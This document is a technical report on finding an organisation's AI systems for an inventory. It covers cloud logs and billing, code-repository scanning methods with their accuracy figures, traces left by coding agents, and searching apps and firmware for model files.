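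Agencies may keep sensitive uses out of the public inventory, but OMB does not allow them to withhold an entry to prevent embarrassment or hide a mistake. Scanning does not change what an agency may publish. Secrecy becomes a problem when staff also withhold these uses from their own organisation. IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because listing them would reveal information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the internal inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive uses. An organisation that scans such systems needs to separate its scan results in a similar way, or they could expose the same sensitive information.

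The entries people declare are often late and then go out of date. At the IRS, 43 use cases had begun before August 2022 but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, the agency started work on a system to identify possible insider threats, but it did not list the system until June 2025. When staff left at short notice in 2025, those who remained could have trouble telling which projects were active, paused or cancelled.

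Scanning should help most here, because the dates of a model's first and last requests do not depend on anyone's memory. Request logs might also have shown that nobody was using the SBA's seven supposedly operational systems. Logs are less useful when a model stays the same but its purpose changes, as with the IRS audit model, so the owner still has to report the change.

The problem is harder to fix when staff don't know what their suppliers provide. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI in its services, so they could have answered every question on the form honestly and still left it out. After GAO raised the matter, the IRS started adding entries for two ID.me use cases. If a supplier runs its models on its own machines, a scan of the customer's systems may show only a connection to that supplier, and only the supplier may know what those machines are running.

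## Scanning cloud accounts

A technical search usually starts with the organisation's cloud accounts, because cloud providers already record what their customers create, run and pay for. An administrator gives the scanner a read-only role in each account so that it can collect these records through the provider's API. Interpreting the records is harder than collecting them. A record may show that somebody is allowed to use a model (*permitted*), that AI software is on a machine (*installed*), that a model is ready to answer requests (*deployed*) or that a program has sent it requests (*called*). Only a call shows that anyone has used the AI, but a scanner may count all four as AI assets.

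A team would normally use the evidence in this order:

| Evidence | What it proves | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource listings | Permitted or deployed, depending on the service | Read access to every account and region | Models outside the provider's AI services |
| Audit logs | Called, when and by which identity | Read access to logs, which may be off | Calls before logging began; calls to outside providers |
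| Billing lines | Called, or deployed at an hourly charge | The organisation's billing data | Free use; the caller and the purpose |
| Disk snapshots and container images | Installed | Permission to copy disks and read stored images | Models that download later; whether anything runs |
| GPU machines | Capacity to run a model | A list of machines | Small models on ordinary processors |
| Network destinations | Contact with a model provider | Logs of traffic or address lookups | Calls through a gateway; models on the same machine |
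| Service identities | Permitted | Read access to permission policies | Keys for outside providers |

### What the provider lists

Listings are most informative where a customer has to set up a model before using it. On Azure OpenAI, somebody must deploy a model before a program can call it, so each deployment shows that somebody chose to set up that model. SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and hosting models, lists the endpoints customers have created. On Google's Vertex AI, now called Agent Platform, customers deploy their own models to endpoints but can call Google's ready-made models without deploying anything.

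Bedrock's list of available models is weak evidence that an organisation uses AI. Administrators used to switch on each model they wanted, so the list recorded their choices. Amazon Web Services (AWS) then announced, in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (October 2025), default access to every model that it runs without the customer reserving machines. A company that has never used AI may now find dozens of available models in its account.

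Subscriptions are better evidence. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the first call to a third-party model automatically subscribes the account to it through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop. But AWS does not sell models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or Qwen through the Marketplace, so a search of subscriptions misses them.

Anthropic also requires new customers to describe their intended use on a form, which provides a rare record of why a customer wants the models. However, one form can cover every account in an organisation, so the description may be too general to identify a use case. Customers who reach Anthropic's models through bedrock-mantle, a newer Bedrock address, don't need the form.

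### Who called the model

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records the main kinds of call to a Bedrock model by default, including who made the call, when, and to which model, as AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains. The console shows events from the past 90 days, and customers who want a longer record have to set up a "trail" that saves them. Calls to Bedrock's agents, knowledge bases and multi-step flows are "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on and pays for them.

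All model calls through bedrock-mantle are data events too. This address accepts requests from the standard OpenAI and Anthropic code libraries, so a developer moving an existing application to Bedrock might well choose it. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* says these events have a different source name, so a saved search for ordinary Bedrock events will miss them even with data events turned on. AWS (2026) confirmed in August that it still fully supports the address and that existing applications need not change.

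According to an accepted answer on AWS's help forum, re:Post, bedrock-mantle calls do not appear in Bedrock's separate invocation logs either, which can record prompts and responses. The answer suggests using CloudTrail and billing alerts instead, but CloudTrail records these calls only if data events are turned on. It can then help show what the AI is used for, as well as that it is used, because it records word for word any labels that callers attach, such as a team name.

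A team can also overcount calls. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail adds a second event at the end with the number of tokens. Both events have the same name and caller, and only the event type distinguishes them. Counting both will double the team's figure for streaming calls.

The other two large providers record less by default. Azure automatically collects metrics such as the number of requests to each deployment, but these don't identify the caller. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says Azure doesn't store the more detailed resource logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says Google's equivalent, the Data Access log, records model calls once the customer has enabled it for the service. Each Google project holds only the logs for its own resources, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging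 information*, so a search of one project won't show activity in another.

An empty search result can mean that nobody called a model or that logging was not turned on. The inventory should record when logging began in each account and list earlier use as unknown.

### Bills, disks and machines

Bills are a useful fallback when logs are missing. A charge for tokens shows that somebody called a model, while an hourly charge for an endpoint shows only that somebody deployed one. A company with many AWS accounts normally gets a combined bill that lists charges by account, including accounts the scanner cannot read. The bill won't show who made the calls or why, and a model on a rented machine appears only as the cost of the machine.

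To find self-hosted models, a scanner has to search files. It takes a snapshot of a machine's disk, attaches the copy to another machine and searches it there, so it does not have to install anything on the original. It looks for model files and, like a code scanner, for AI packages by name. Files in GGUF, a common format for open-weight language models, are easy to recognise because their contents begin with those four letters, even if the file has been renamed. Models in files with general extensions such as .bin are harder to recognise because many kinds of software use the same extensions.

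A file on disk may be left over from an abandoned experiment, and a package may be installed only because another package needs it. The snapshot does not include models in separate cloud storage or anything the program downloads after the scan.

Scanners can also miss container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They usually read images in the registry where an organisation stores them, but a team can run an image straight from the internet. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security product that scans Azure, AWS and Google accounts, missed such images in its vulnerability scans of containers on Amazon's and Google's Kubernetes services. Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* (2026) announced a June preview that also checks images first found running. Vulnerability scans can reveal AI libraries, but a library with no known flaw may not appear in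 the findings.

Most large models run on processors called GPUs, and the team can list the machines that have them in minutes. The list only provides leads, because engineers also use GPUs for video and simulations, and a small model that scores CVs can run on an ordinary processor. The team can use the list to decide which disks to search first.

### Destinations and permissions

An application that runs on AWS but calls OpenAI directly won't appear in any of AWS's AI listings, but it can appear in network records. When a program contacts a model provider, it first looks up the address for the provider's domain name, and a log of these lookups shows which machine looked up which name. Traffic logs are less helpful because they usually contain only numerical addresses, which unrelated websites may share. A lookup doesn't prove that the program received a response from a model, and if the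 company sends all its requests through a gateway, the log may show only the gateway.

Service identities are the accounts that programs use to access other services. Their policies show which programs may call a model, but administrators often grant more access than a program needs. The security company Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations have over-privileged AI identities. A list of every identity with permission to call Bedrock will therefore include many that never call it. The team also has to check organisation-wide policies, which can block a call that an individual policy allows. Identities are most useful alongside logs, because an identity's name, such as "cv-ranking-service", may be the first clue to what the calls are for.

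### One account from listing to register

Suppose an insurance company scans a Bedrock account. The company's register lists two AI use cases for the account, a customer chatbot and a tool that summarises letters. The scanner's first request returns 30 available models. A second request, for custom models, returns one more, a ready-made model that somebody has fine-tuned (trained further) on the company's data. A scanner that made only the first request would have missed the fine-tuned model.

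The team then searches 90 days of CloudTrail events and finds 9,000 for model calls. Of these, 3,000 mark the end of a streamed answer, which leaves 6,000 calls:

| Caller | Model | Calls | In the register? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Chatbot's service identity | Available model A | 4,500 | Yes |
| Letter tool's service identity | Available model B | 1,180 | Yes |
| An employee, from the console | Available model C | 20 | No |
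| An unfamiliar service identity | Fine-tuned model | 300 | No |

If the log identifies the fine-tuned model only by its deployment address, the team has to match that address against the resource listing. CloudTrail also records by default who starts a fine-tuning job, but if the job is more than 90 days old, the team needs a saved trail to find that person. The training data consists of past claims with fraud labels, so the model probably flags suspicious claims. The team still has to ask the model's owner what happens to flagged claims.

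The team adds a new entry for the fraud model. The employee's 20 calls may be a test or the start of a pilot, so the team asks the employee about them. The other 27 models need no entries, but the team can't yet say that nobody uses them. Data events are off, so the team turns them on and checks again a month later for calls through bedrock-mantle.

In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) report a very similar result from a governance platform of the same name. On 6 April 2026 their probe found 31 available Bedrock models in Amazon's Sydney region and four active ones. A fine-tuned classifier in production was missing from the register and had no owner or risk rating.

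The environment was probably staged. The company is called "Acme Financial Services Pty Ltd", and Acme is a stock name for an invented business. Bandara and colleagues call the workspace "representative" and do not identify a real customer. They also describe a "live evidence run", which could mean that real software scanned a test account. If they built the account, they may have put the unregistered model there themselves. Finding that model would show that the probe can compare a listing with a register, but not how much AI the probe would miss in a working company. Even in a real company, scanning one workspace in one region, with no independent count of the AI there, would not be enough to calculate recall.

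The platform's other method is to read traces, the records that developers' monitoring tools keep of each model call, and register any system it does not recognise. This works only if a developer has set up tracing, so Bandara and colleagues go too far in arguing that it "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems". Where traces exist, they can be very informative. For example, the probe found an application calling "gpt-4o-latest", a name whose underlying version can change, so the inventory's version field could go out of date without anyone editing the application.

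The probes are meant to read only metadata, such as settings and resource names. They use temporary credentials under two standard AWS policies, ReadOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit. But ReadOnlyAccess also permits opening many stored files, so a customer who grants it has to rely on the scanner's code not to open them. A company that wants a firmer limit can write a narrower policy.

### What a product can look for

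A scanner detects only the services its maker has programmed it to recognise. Microsoft's *Enable Defender for Cloud AI security posture management* lists five for Defender for Cloud: Azure OpenAI, Azure AI Foundry, Azure Machine Learning, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Support for Vertex AI was still in preview in December 2025, according to *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog. Microsoft's *AI security posture management*, which appears to be an older page, lists only three of the five but advertises "full visibility of AI workloads from code to cloud".

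SageMaker is not on the list, so Defender could report no AI at a company that hosts its models there. The models may still appear elsewhere in Defender. In March, parulseth (2026) announced a broader inventory of AWS and Google resources, including some for machine learning, in *New innovations in Microsoft Defender*. The same post introduced a scanner that continuously checks models stored in Azure Machine Learning. Developers can also run the scanner from the command line on model files in software they are building, but neither use searches rented servers for forgotten model files.

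Other products have different limits. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported services in Cortex Cloud AI Security* does include SageMaker, but full AI discovery in Azure requires a particular scanning mode. Two products could therefore report different totals for the same company even if both work correctly. Before comparing totals, a buyer should list the AI services the company is known to use and check whether each product's current documentation covers them.

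The results also depend on which licences an organisation holds. Defender for Cloud still finds Foundry accounts and projects, but since 1 July 2026 customers have needed a separate licence, Microsoft Agent 365, to discover the agents inside them. Microsoft has also stopped Defender's connectors from finding agents in other companies' clouds, and directs customers to a preview feature in its agent registry instead. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows the company's licensing, confirmed in July that customers had to move to Agent 365 for comparable features. The five-service guidance still includes agents because it predates the change. An organisation without the new licence may have seen its count of agents drop in July even though all of them were still running.

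### What large scans have found

Companies that sell cloud scanners can get a broader picture of AI use by combining results from many customers. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of organisations use managed AI services. Wiz analysed hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025, using anonymised configuration data, automated discovery of AI assets and investigations by its staff.

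Wiz found self-hosted models at 63% of organisations. Of those, 68% got at least some of their models inside third-party software, and 18% got them only that way. That means about 43% of all the organisations had models that came inside third-party software, and about 11% had only such models, with no sign of having deployed one themselves. A survey about self-hosting could miss that 11%, because they could truthfully answer "no".

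The summary on Wiz's website gives 90% as the share with self-hosted models. In the full report, 90% is the share with self-hosted AI software, a broader category, and 63% is the share with models. The full report also switches between "environments" and "organizations" when giving the same percentages, although one organisation can have many environments.

Wiz calls its adoption figures "lower-bound estimates" because they count only signs of AI that it could observe in the environments it scanned. An organisation whose only model has an unfamiliar file name would count as having none, so the true share should be higher, unless false detections inflate the figure. The 18% of organisations counted as using AI "only through third-party software" is not a lower bound, because the scanner would wrongly add an organisation to this group if it missed a model that the organisation had deployed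 itself. Wiz's finding that 42% of organisations depend on a single managed model is not a lower bound either, because a missed model could be their second.

The figures are also not a lower bound for organisations in general, and Wiz does not present them as a measure of global adoption. The environments presumably belong mostly to Wiz's customers, which use the cloud enough to pay for cloud security and so may use more AI than average. Wiz benefits if companies believe they have AI they cannot see. Google, which sells AI models and cloud services, owns Wiz (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

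Wiz's figures are also hard to compare between years. Its *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025) put self-hosted models at 75% of organisations, up from 42% a year earlier. The 2026 figure of 63% would be a sharp fall, yet the new report says self-hosting "continues to expand". The difference more likely reflects a change in the sample or in what Wiz counts as a model than companies removing their models. The rise in managed services, from 74% to 81%, is more plausible but may also reflect such a change.

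Orca Security, a competitor of Wiz, gives a lower estimate. Its *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that more than half of over 1,200 organisations had AI running in production in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures can be right, because Wiz's 81% covers managed services anywhere in the cloud, including test accounts. Growth in AI use can't explain the gap, since Orca's data is more recent.

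Wiz's and Orca's figures on agents are also not directly comparable. Wiz found self-hosted agent technology at 57% of organisations, while Orca found agent frameworks in production at 56% of organisations that had adopted AI, so Orca's share of all organisations must be lower.

Woo reports that Azure OpenAI was present at over half of organisations that use Azure, up from 39% in Orca's 2024 report, and Vertex AI at 32% of those that use Google Cloud, up from 24%. These figures don't measure how much anyone uses the services. Orca also found that 29.5% of AI adopters had at least one AI credential stored insecurely. For an inventory, such a credential can help identify an outside provider that the cloud account's own AI listings would not show.

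### Accounts the scanner was never connected to

All these methods need access to an account, so an account that nobody has connected usually does not appear in the results. Defender's AI discovery needs a paid plan on each Azure subscription, and an administrator has to update its permissions in AWS. In December 2025 chrisjeffreyuk gave the price as $5.11 per billable resource per month. To save money, an organisation might leave out its test accounts, where developers are most likely to try new models.

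The first check is to compare the accounts the scanner can read with the provider's own list. If a company has 50 known AWS accounts and the scanner can read 42, it covers 84% of them, but the other eight may hold much more or much less than 16% of the company's AI. The combined bill can show which of the eight pay for Bedrock or GPU machines, and so which to connect first. Regions need the same check, because a scan of Sydney will not find an endpoint in Frankfurt.

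Some cloud accounts appear on neither the company's account list nor its bill. Expense claims sometimes reveal accounts that developers opened with a personal card, and contracts sometimes reveal that the company's application runs in a contractor's account. A newly acquired subsidiary may have its own Azure organisation, with separate administrators and bills, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the subsidiary.

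## Scanning code repositories

A cloud log can show that a program called a model, but it rarely shows why. The program's source code may show which feature makes the call, what data goes in and what happens to the answer. It can also reveal models and outside providers that don't appear in any of the company's cloud accounts. Developers usually use a service such as GitHub to keep code in repositories, which are project folders with a history of every change. With read access, a scanner can copy each repository and search the copy without touching a running system.

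A match in a repository is weaker evidence than a logged call, because it shows only that somebody wrote the code. Software written with AI does not always use AI, so if a scanner marks a repository "AI", somebody still has to work out whether the product calls a model, developers used one to write the code, or both.

### One file, six methods

Suppose a company's recruitment repository contains this invented Python file:

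```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification
from settings import CV_MODEL
from cv_tools import score

# Replaces the old OpenAI version
chosen = CV_MODEL
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(chosen)

def shortlist(applicants):
    return [a for a in applicants if score(model, a) >= 0.6]
```

The model's name is in a separate file, `settings.py`:

```python
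import os
CV_MODEL = os.getenv("CV_MODEL", "example/cv-match-small")
```

The last line looks for an environment variable, a value that an administrator sets on the server. If there is none, the program uses `example/cv-match-small`. The repository's dependency file, which lists the packages the program needs, includes `transformers`, a library from the AI company Hugging Face for running models. It also still includes `openai`, which nobody removed when the program changed.

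| Method | What it reports | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | "OpenAI" and "transformers" | The program no longer uses OpenAI |
| Dependency file | The packages `openai` and `transformers` | Which files use them, if any |
| Imports | This file uses `transformers` | Whether it loads a model |
| Syntax tree | A call that loads a model called `chosen` | The model's real name |
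| Variable tracing | The default name, `example/cv-match-small` | The name set on the live server |
| Language model | The program drops applicants who score below 0.6 | Whether a recruiter looks at them anyway |

Keyword search works in any programming language and needs little preparation. It can also find API keys and the web addresses of model providers. But it treats comments, documentation and working code alike, so it can report a supplier that the company no longer uses.

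A dependency file is short and has a standard format, so a team can check thousands of repositories quickly. The file lists the packages a project uses, but developers rarely declare models this way. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models and found that only 21.2% documented those models outside the code.

Imports show which files use a package. They don't prove that a model runs, because `transformers` also contains tools for preparing text.

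To go further, the scanner converts the file into a *syntax tree*, a structured outline of its imports, function calls and arguments that leaves out comments. The scanner then looks for a *signature*, which is the import of a library combined with a call to one of that library's functions for loading a model. It needs both parts because different libraries reuse the same function names. For example, `load()` opens a model in the language-processing library spaCy but an ordinary data file in `json`. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) compiled 474 signatures from 27 Python libraries. In the recruitment file, the scanner would match the import and the call to `from_pretrained()`, but it would not find the model's name, only the variable `chosen` that holds it.

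Variable tracing works backwards from that argument. `chosen` takes its value from `CV_MODEL`, which comes from `settings.py`. A scanner that reads one file at a time stops at the import, while one that follows imports can reach the default name. Neither can read the environment variable on the live server, so the inventory should record the name as a default until somebody checks the live value.

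A language model can read the whole repository and describe what the program is for, which none of the other methods can do. Its description is a draft for the owner to confirm, and it should cite the file and line behind each statement. Jiang and colleagues tested language models on the easier task of reading model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. On 50 cards, GPT-4-turbo extracted details such as the licence and training data with 94% accuracy, at about three cents per card. A cheaper set-up with GPT-3.5 reached 67%. Today's models are far more capable, but accuracy on model cards is weak evidence of how often a model would overlook a call in a large repository. Sending private code to an outside provider is itself an AI use case and needs its own entry.

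### How far each step narrows the results

PeaTMOSS is a dataset of open-source projects that use pre-trained models, collected in mid-2023. Jiang and colleagues began with a text search of public GitHub repositories with at least five stars (user bookmarks). They then used syntax trees to remove false matches, such as commented-out calls. This left 28,575 repositories with model-loading calls. They linked 15,129 of these to a total of 2,530 named models.

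The other 13,446 repositories, or 47%, also contained loading calls. According to Yasmin and colleagues, the dataset links a call to a model only if the call itself contains the model's name as fixed text. The invented recruitment file would therefore count among the 28,575 but not the 15,129. A company that kept only the repositories with named models would lose almost half of those where it had found a loading call.

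Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, improved on this method two years later. They searched GitHub in June and July 2025 with 355 signatures from 26 libraries:

| Step | Repositories | Files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text matches a signature | 239,586 | 730,891 |
| Passes filters for quality and activity | 10,260 | 56,462 |
| Analysis confirms the call and names the model | 4,067 | 15,599 |

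The filters removed 96% of the repositories, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether they contain AI. A repository had to be written mainly in Python, have at least five stars or five forks (copies that other users make), and show activity since the start of 2025. Tutorials and homework were also removed. These filters suit a study of well-maintained public software, but not a company's search of its own code. Private repositories may have no stars, and a program that nobody has edited since 2023 may still run every night.

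The last step removed another 60% of the repositories, some of which were false matches. Banyongrakkul and colleagues checked 383 files by hand and found 73 false positives, or 19%. If that share holds for all 56,462 files, about 45,700 of them loaded a model, but the analysis confirmed only 15,599. It would then have missed roughly 30,000 files with genuine calls.

The most likely reason is that the analysis could not find the model's name or match it to Hugging Face's catalogue. It can follow a name through variables, including where the program chooses between two models, but it may miss names in configuration files, command-line instructions or function parameters. It may also miss models that a program loads from a local folder, which matters for companies because a model that a team has fine-tuned on its own data may never have had a public name.

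Tracing variables still helped a lot. On the 383 files, the new method produced 52% fewer false positives than the PeaTMOSS method and covered 64% more of the files that load models. The researchers had used the same files to find what needed fixing, so the gain on other files may be smaller.

The 2025 total of 4,067 is lower than PeaTMOSS's 15,129 because its filters were stricter, so the difference does not show that fewer projects use AI. Both datasets leave out most programs that send prompts to a managed service, because they were built by searching for signatures of libraries that load models from public collections. A company whose applications all call Amazon Bedrock could get a count of zero from either method.

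Even a confirmed call may not belong to a product. Yasmin and colleagues read the introductory pages of a sample of 650 popular repositories from PeaTMOSS. In 401 of them, the model performed a core function such as answering questions or recognising objects. Most of the rest were frameworks that help other developers use models, or teaching materials. A company's own code may contain fewer tutorials, but it will have shared libraries and training exercises that should not each be counted as a use case.

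### What the accuracy figures measure

SpecDetect4LLM is an open-source scanner for Python programs that call language models. It looks for poor coding practices, or "code smells", such as not limiting the length of the model's answer. The first paper on it, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), reported a precision of 86.06%. The paper did not estimate recall, because that would have meant checking every file by hand for smells the scanner had missed.

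The full study, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), measures recall. Seven people labelled a sample of 381 files without seeing the scanner's results. The abstract gives a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 71.8%, but the results section gives 85.5% and 76.9%. The second pair is more reliable because it matches the detailed counts, which total 183 correct detections, 31 false ones and 55 misses.

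Recall here is the share of bad practices that the scanner found in the sampled files. None of these figures measures the share of AI that it finds. The researchers chose projects that already appeared to use language models, and sampled from files that call those models. Recall could therefore be high even if the scanner overlooked every program that uses AI in an unfamiliar way. A buyer who sees "77% recall" in a brochure should ask what the tester counted and how the files were chosen.

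SpecDetect4LLM reads one file at a time, and 60 of its 86 errors arose because it could not follow a value through variables, shared code or other files. Another 14 involved settings that the program receives from elsewhere in the project or when it runs. The other 12 depended on which path the program takes, for instance when it chooses between two ways of contacting a model. The same coding patterns can hide a model's name, or the entire call, from a scan used to build an inventory.

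One of the scanner's rules flags calls that don't name a fixed version of the model, which matters for the inventory's version field. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found at least one such call in 381 of 692 projects, or 55%. Among projects that load open models, Banyongrakkul and colleagues report that only 12% specify an exact revision. Where the code doesn't fix a version, a scan can give the name of the model but not the version that is running.

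Speed is not much of an obstacle. SpecDetect4LLM processed 171,194 files in just over ten hours on a single laptop, and half of the files took less than 0.03 seconds each. The slowest took 27 minutes, and many of the slowest files were large test suites or copies of other people's libraries. A team can set a time limit for each file, provided it lists any files the scanner did not finish instead of counting them as free of AI.

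### False alarms

Banyongrakkul and colleagues found four kinds of false positive among their 73. Some signatures were in comments, some calls belonged to unrelated libraries with similar function names, some files were examples or demonstrations, and some were part of third-party packages that a developer had copied into the repository. Syntax trees and import checks filter out the comments and unrelated libraries. For the examples and copied packages, the scanner has to check the file's location, because the code does load a model.

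Tests cause a similar problem. Developers sometimes add a second model only to check the first, or use a small stand-in so that tests run faster. Banyongrakkul and colleagues examined developers' stated reasons for changing models and found that testing accounted for nearly a third of the changes. A scan that counts these test models the same as those in a live product will overstate what the product uses.

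Dead code is harder to recognise. A function that loads a model may remain in a repository for years after programs stop calling it. The scanner can check whether any other code calls the function, but it can miss calls in programs that choose their functions only when they run. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects add models far more often than they remove them, and warn that unused references could build up in tests and settings.

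Labelling doubtful matches is safer than deleting them, because a folder called "examples" may contain a script that a manager runs every Friday. The team can mark a match as "test", "example" or "copied package" and leave it out of the count of live assets, then review it if logs record the program calling a model. A copied package that runs with the product belongs in the inventory as an inherited model.

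### Misses

A program can use a model without any AI library by sending the prompt to the provider's web address with general-purpose code for web requests. Dependency files and imports then contain no sign of AI, and a search for model-loading calls finds no match. A keyword search may still find the provider's address, unless the program reads it from the server's settings. The deeper methods therefore do not replace keyword searches, and a team should keep unexplained keyword matches as leads.

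Internal wrappers also hide AI use. Suppose a platform team writes a function called `ask_assistant()` that sends a prompt to Azure OpenAI, and 40 other teams use it. A scanner that checks only for public libraries will report one AI asset, in the platform team's repository, and miss 40 applications that may have very different purposes. The people running the scan can fix this by adding `ask_assistant()` to the list of signatures and scanning again. If other functions call it, they can trace the callers of those functions too. Yasmin and colleagues traced model-loading functions this way through up to six levels of callers. In a trial on 120 projects, they found more than 95% of the related activity within three or four levels.

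Notebooks are documents that combine code, text and results, and data scientists often try out models in them. They are saved as `.ipynb` files, so a scanner that reads only `.py` files will skip them. SpecDetect4LLM's large test covered only `.py` files. A scanner can extract the code from a notebook and analyse it normally, although somebody may have run the pieces in a different order from the one on the page.

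Low-code tools let staff build a workflow by arranging blocks on a screen. A block that sends customer emails to a model may exist only on the tool supplier's platform, not in the company's repositories. To find it, the platform's administrator has to export the workflows or list them through the API. Scans can also miss AI in more ordinary code if it is written in a language they don't cover. PeaTMOSS, its successor and SpecDetect4LLM all look for AI in Python code, so a company that writes mainly in Java would need different signatures.

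### Was the code written with AI?

Coding agents often leave visible traces, and a scanner can search for them much as it searches for models. Some are in files. Others are in commits, the saved changes that make up a repository's history, or in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogue many of them:

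| Trace | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files | Instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, or a folder called `.cursor` | Somebody may have set up the agent and never used it |
| Commit trailers | A last line that names Claude as co-author | Users can turn the line off |
| Branch names | A line of work whose name begins with `codex/` | Users can change the prefix |
| Labels | A pull request with the label "codex" | Many agents don't add one |

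Developers also mention AI in comments inside the code, such as "generated by ChatGPT".

The usual estimate of coding agent adoption comes from the same team. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of 63 agents in February 2026 and put adoption at between 22.20% and 28.66%. The lower figure combines the 12.08% of projects that had agent files with the 11.51% of the remaining projects that had traces in their commits or pull requests. The upper figure allows for hidden use. Many projects with agent files show no agent in their commits, and the paper assumes that agent use goes undetected in commits equally often in projects without agent files.

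Each project in the sample had at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before the researchers drew the sample. Most of the hundreds of millions of projects on GitHub would not qualify, so the finding does not describe all GitHub projects, although people often report it that way.

These traces produce few false positives. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 examples each of files, commits and pull requests, and found that 1% or less overall were clearly false positives. Another 3% were borderline, such as agent files that dealt only with reviewing code. They kept errors low partly by leaving out ambiguous signs like the filename `CONVENTIONS.md`, which one agent's website recommends for instructions but many projects use for rules meant for people.

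Recall, the share of agents' work that a scan finds, is unknown because nobody has a list of the work that left no trace. Robbes and colleagues, in their catalogue of traces, found that more than 40% of projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits. About 20% of projects with agent files kept all of them out of the repository by naming them in `.gitignore`, a list of files not to store. That list is usually public, so it still reveals that an agent was used. Other developers keep their agent's instructions in a different repository, or tell it never to sign its work.

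Newer projects are much more likely to use agents. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and estimated in April 2026 that 72% to 76% used agents. By then the estimate for the older projects had reached 26% to 33%. The new sample may exaggerate the difference, since projects that reach 100 commits within a few months are more likely to have used an agent. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents, and developers of such tools are likely to use agents themselves.

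The same study suggests that the traces may miss many commits made by agents. The median commit that looked human added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people began writing so much more, and suspect that agents made many of these commits without signing them. But young projects may also add code in larger blocks, so the difference does not measure hidden use.

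Searching commit messages for product names is less precise than looking for trailers, because it doesn't separate AI used to write the code from AI built into the product. A message such as "Add Claude to the help desk" describes a product feature, and a person may have written all the code. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026), Tamura and Tsugawa searched public commit messages for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. They warn that neither a match nor its absence shows whether a developer used the tool. Among repositories created in September 2025, the share with a match ranged from 0.8% for Java to 6.1% for Rust. These figures are far below the 22% in *Agentic Much?*, but the two studies used different traces and dates, and Tamura and Tsugawa did not require projects to have stars or a long history.

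Code comments can show which part of a file an AI tool helped with. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, ran 480 searches that combined the names of AI tools with verbs such as "generated" and "suggested", and got 66,960 matches. They kept the 35,361 that were in comments added between December 2022 and March 2026. False positives remained. While labelling a sample of 500, they discarded and replaced 173 comments, including some by a programmer named Claude. GitHub returned no more than 1,000 files per search, so a company will get fuller results by searching its own copies of the code.

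The inventory's collective entry for generating code can cover these agents, with the repositories that contain traces listed as evidence. A customer or insurer may ask a company to certify that people wrote a program, and a lack of traces is not enough to do that. The company would need records from the agents or a search of the laptops on which they run.

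## Finding AI inside devices and bought software

A company rarely has the source code of the phones, cameras, medical scanners and office programs it buys, so it usually can't scan their code. An analyst can unpack the installed files of some of these products and look for an AI model. For the rest, the company has to ask the supplier and decide how far to trust the answer.

### Unpacking an app or a device

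An Android app comes as one compressed file called an APK. It contains the compiled program, a `lib` folder of ready-made libraries and an `assets` folder for data such as images and sounds. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), AI models are typically in the `assets` folder or among the app's other raw data files, and one app may have several models that work together.

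Firmware, the software built into a device, takes more work to search. The analyst downloads a copy from the maker's website or reads it off a device, then decompresses the file system inside and searches it like any other disk. Getting a copy can be the hardest step. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of software libraries in internet-connected devices, covered 6,901 firmware images from 21 makers, but another 16 makers had no web service to download from. The study's tools could not open some of the images because of their formats. The study did not look for AI, but a search for AI models would face the same obstacles.

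Once the files are open, the analyst can look for four kinds of clue:

| Clue | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | "GGUF" at the start of a GGUF file; "TFL3" near the start of a TensorFlow Lite file | ONNX, another common format, has no such marker, so the scanner has to try reading the file as a model |
| File name | `.tflite`, `.onnx`, or a folder called `models` | Developers can name files as they like |
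| Inference library | `libtensorflowlite_jni.so` | The app may include the library and never use it |
| Accelerator call | A request to Apple's Neural Engine or Qualcomm's Hexagon | Small models can run without a special chip |

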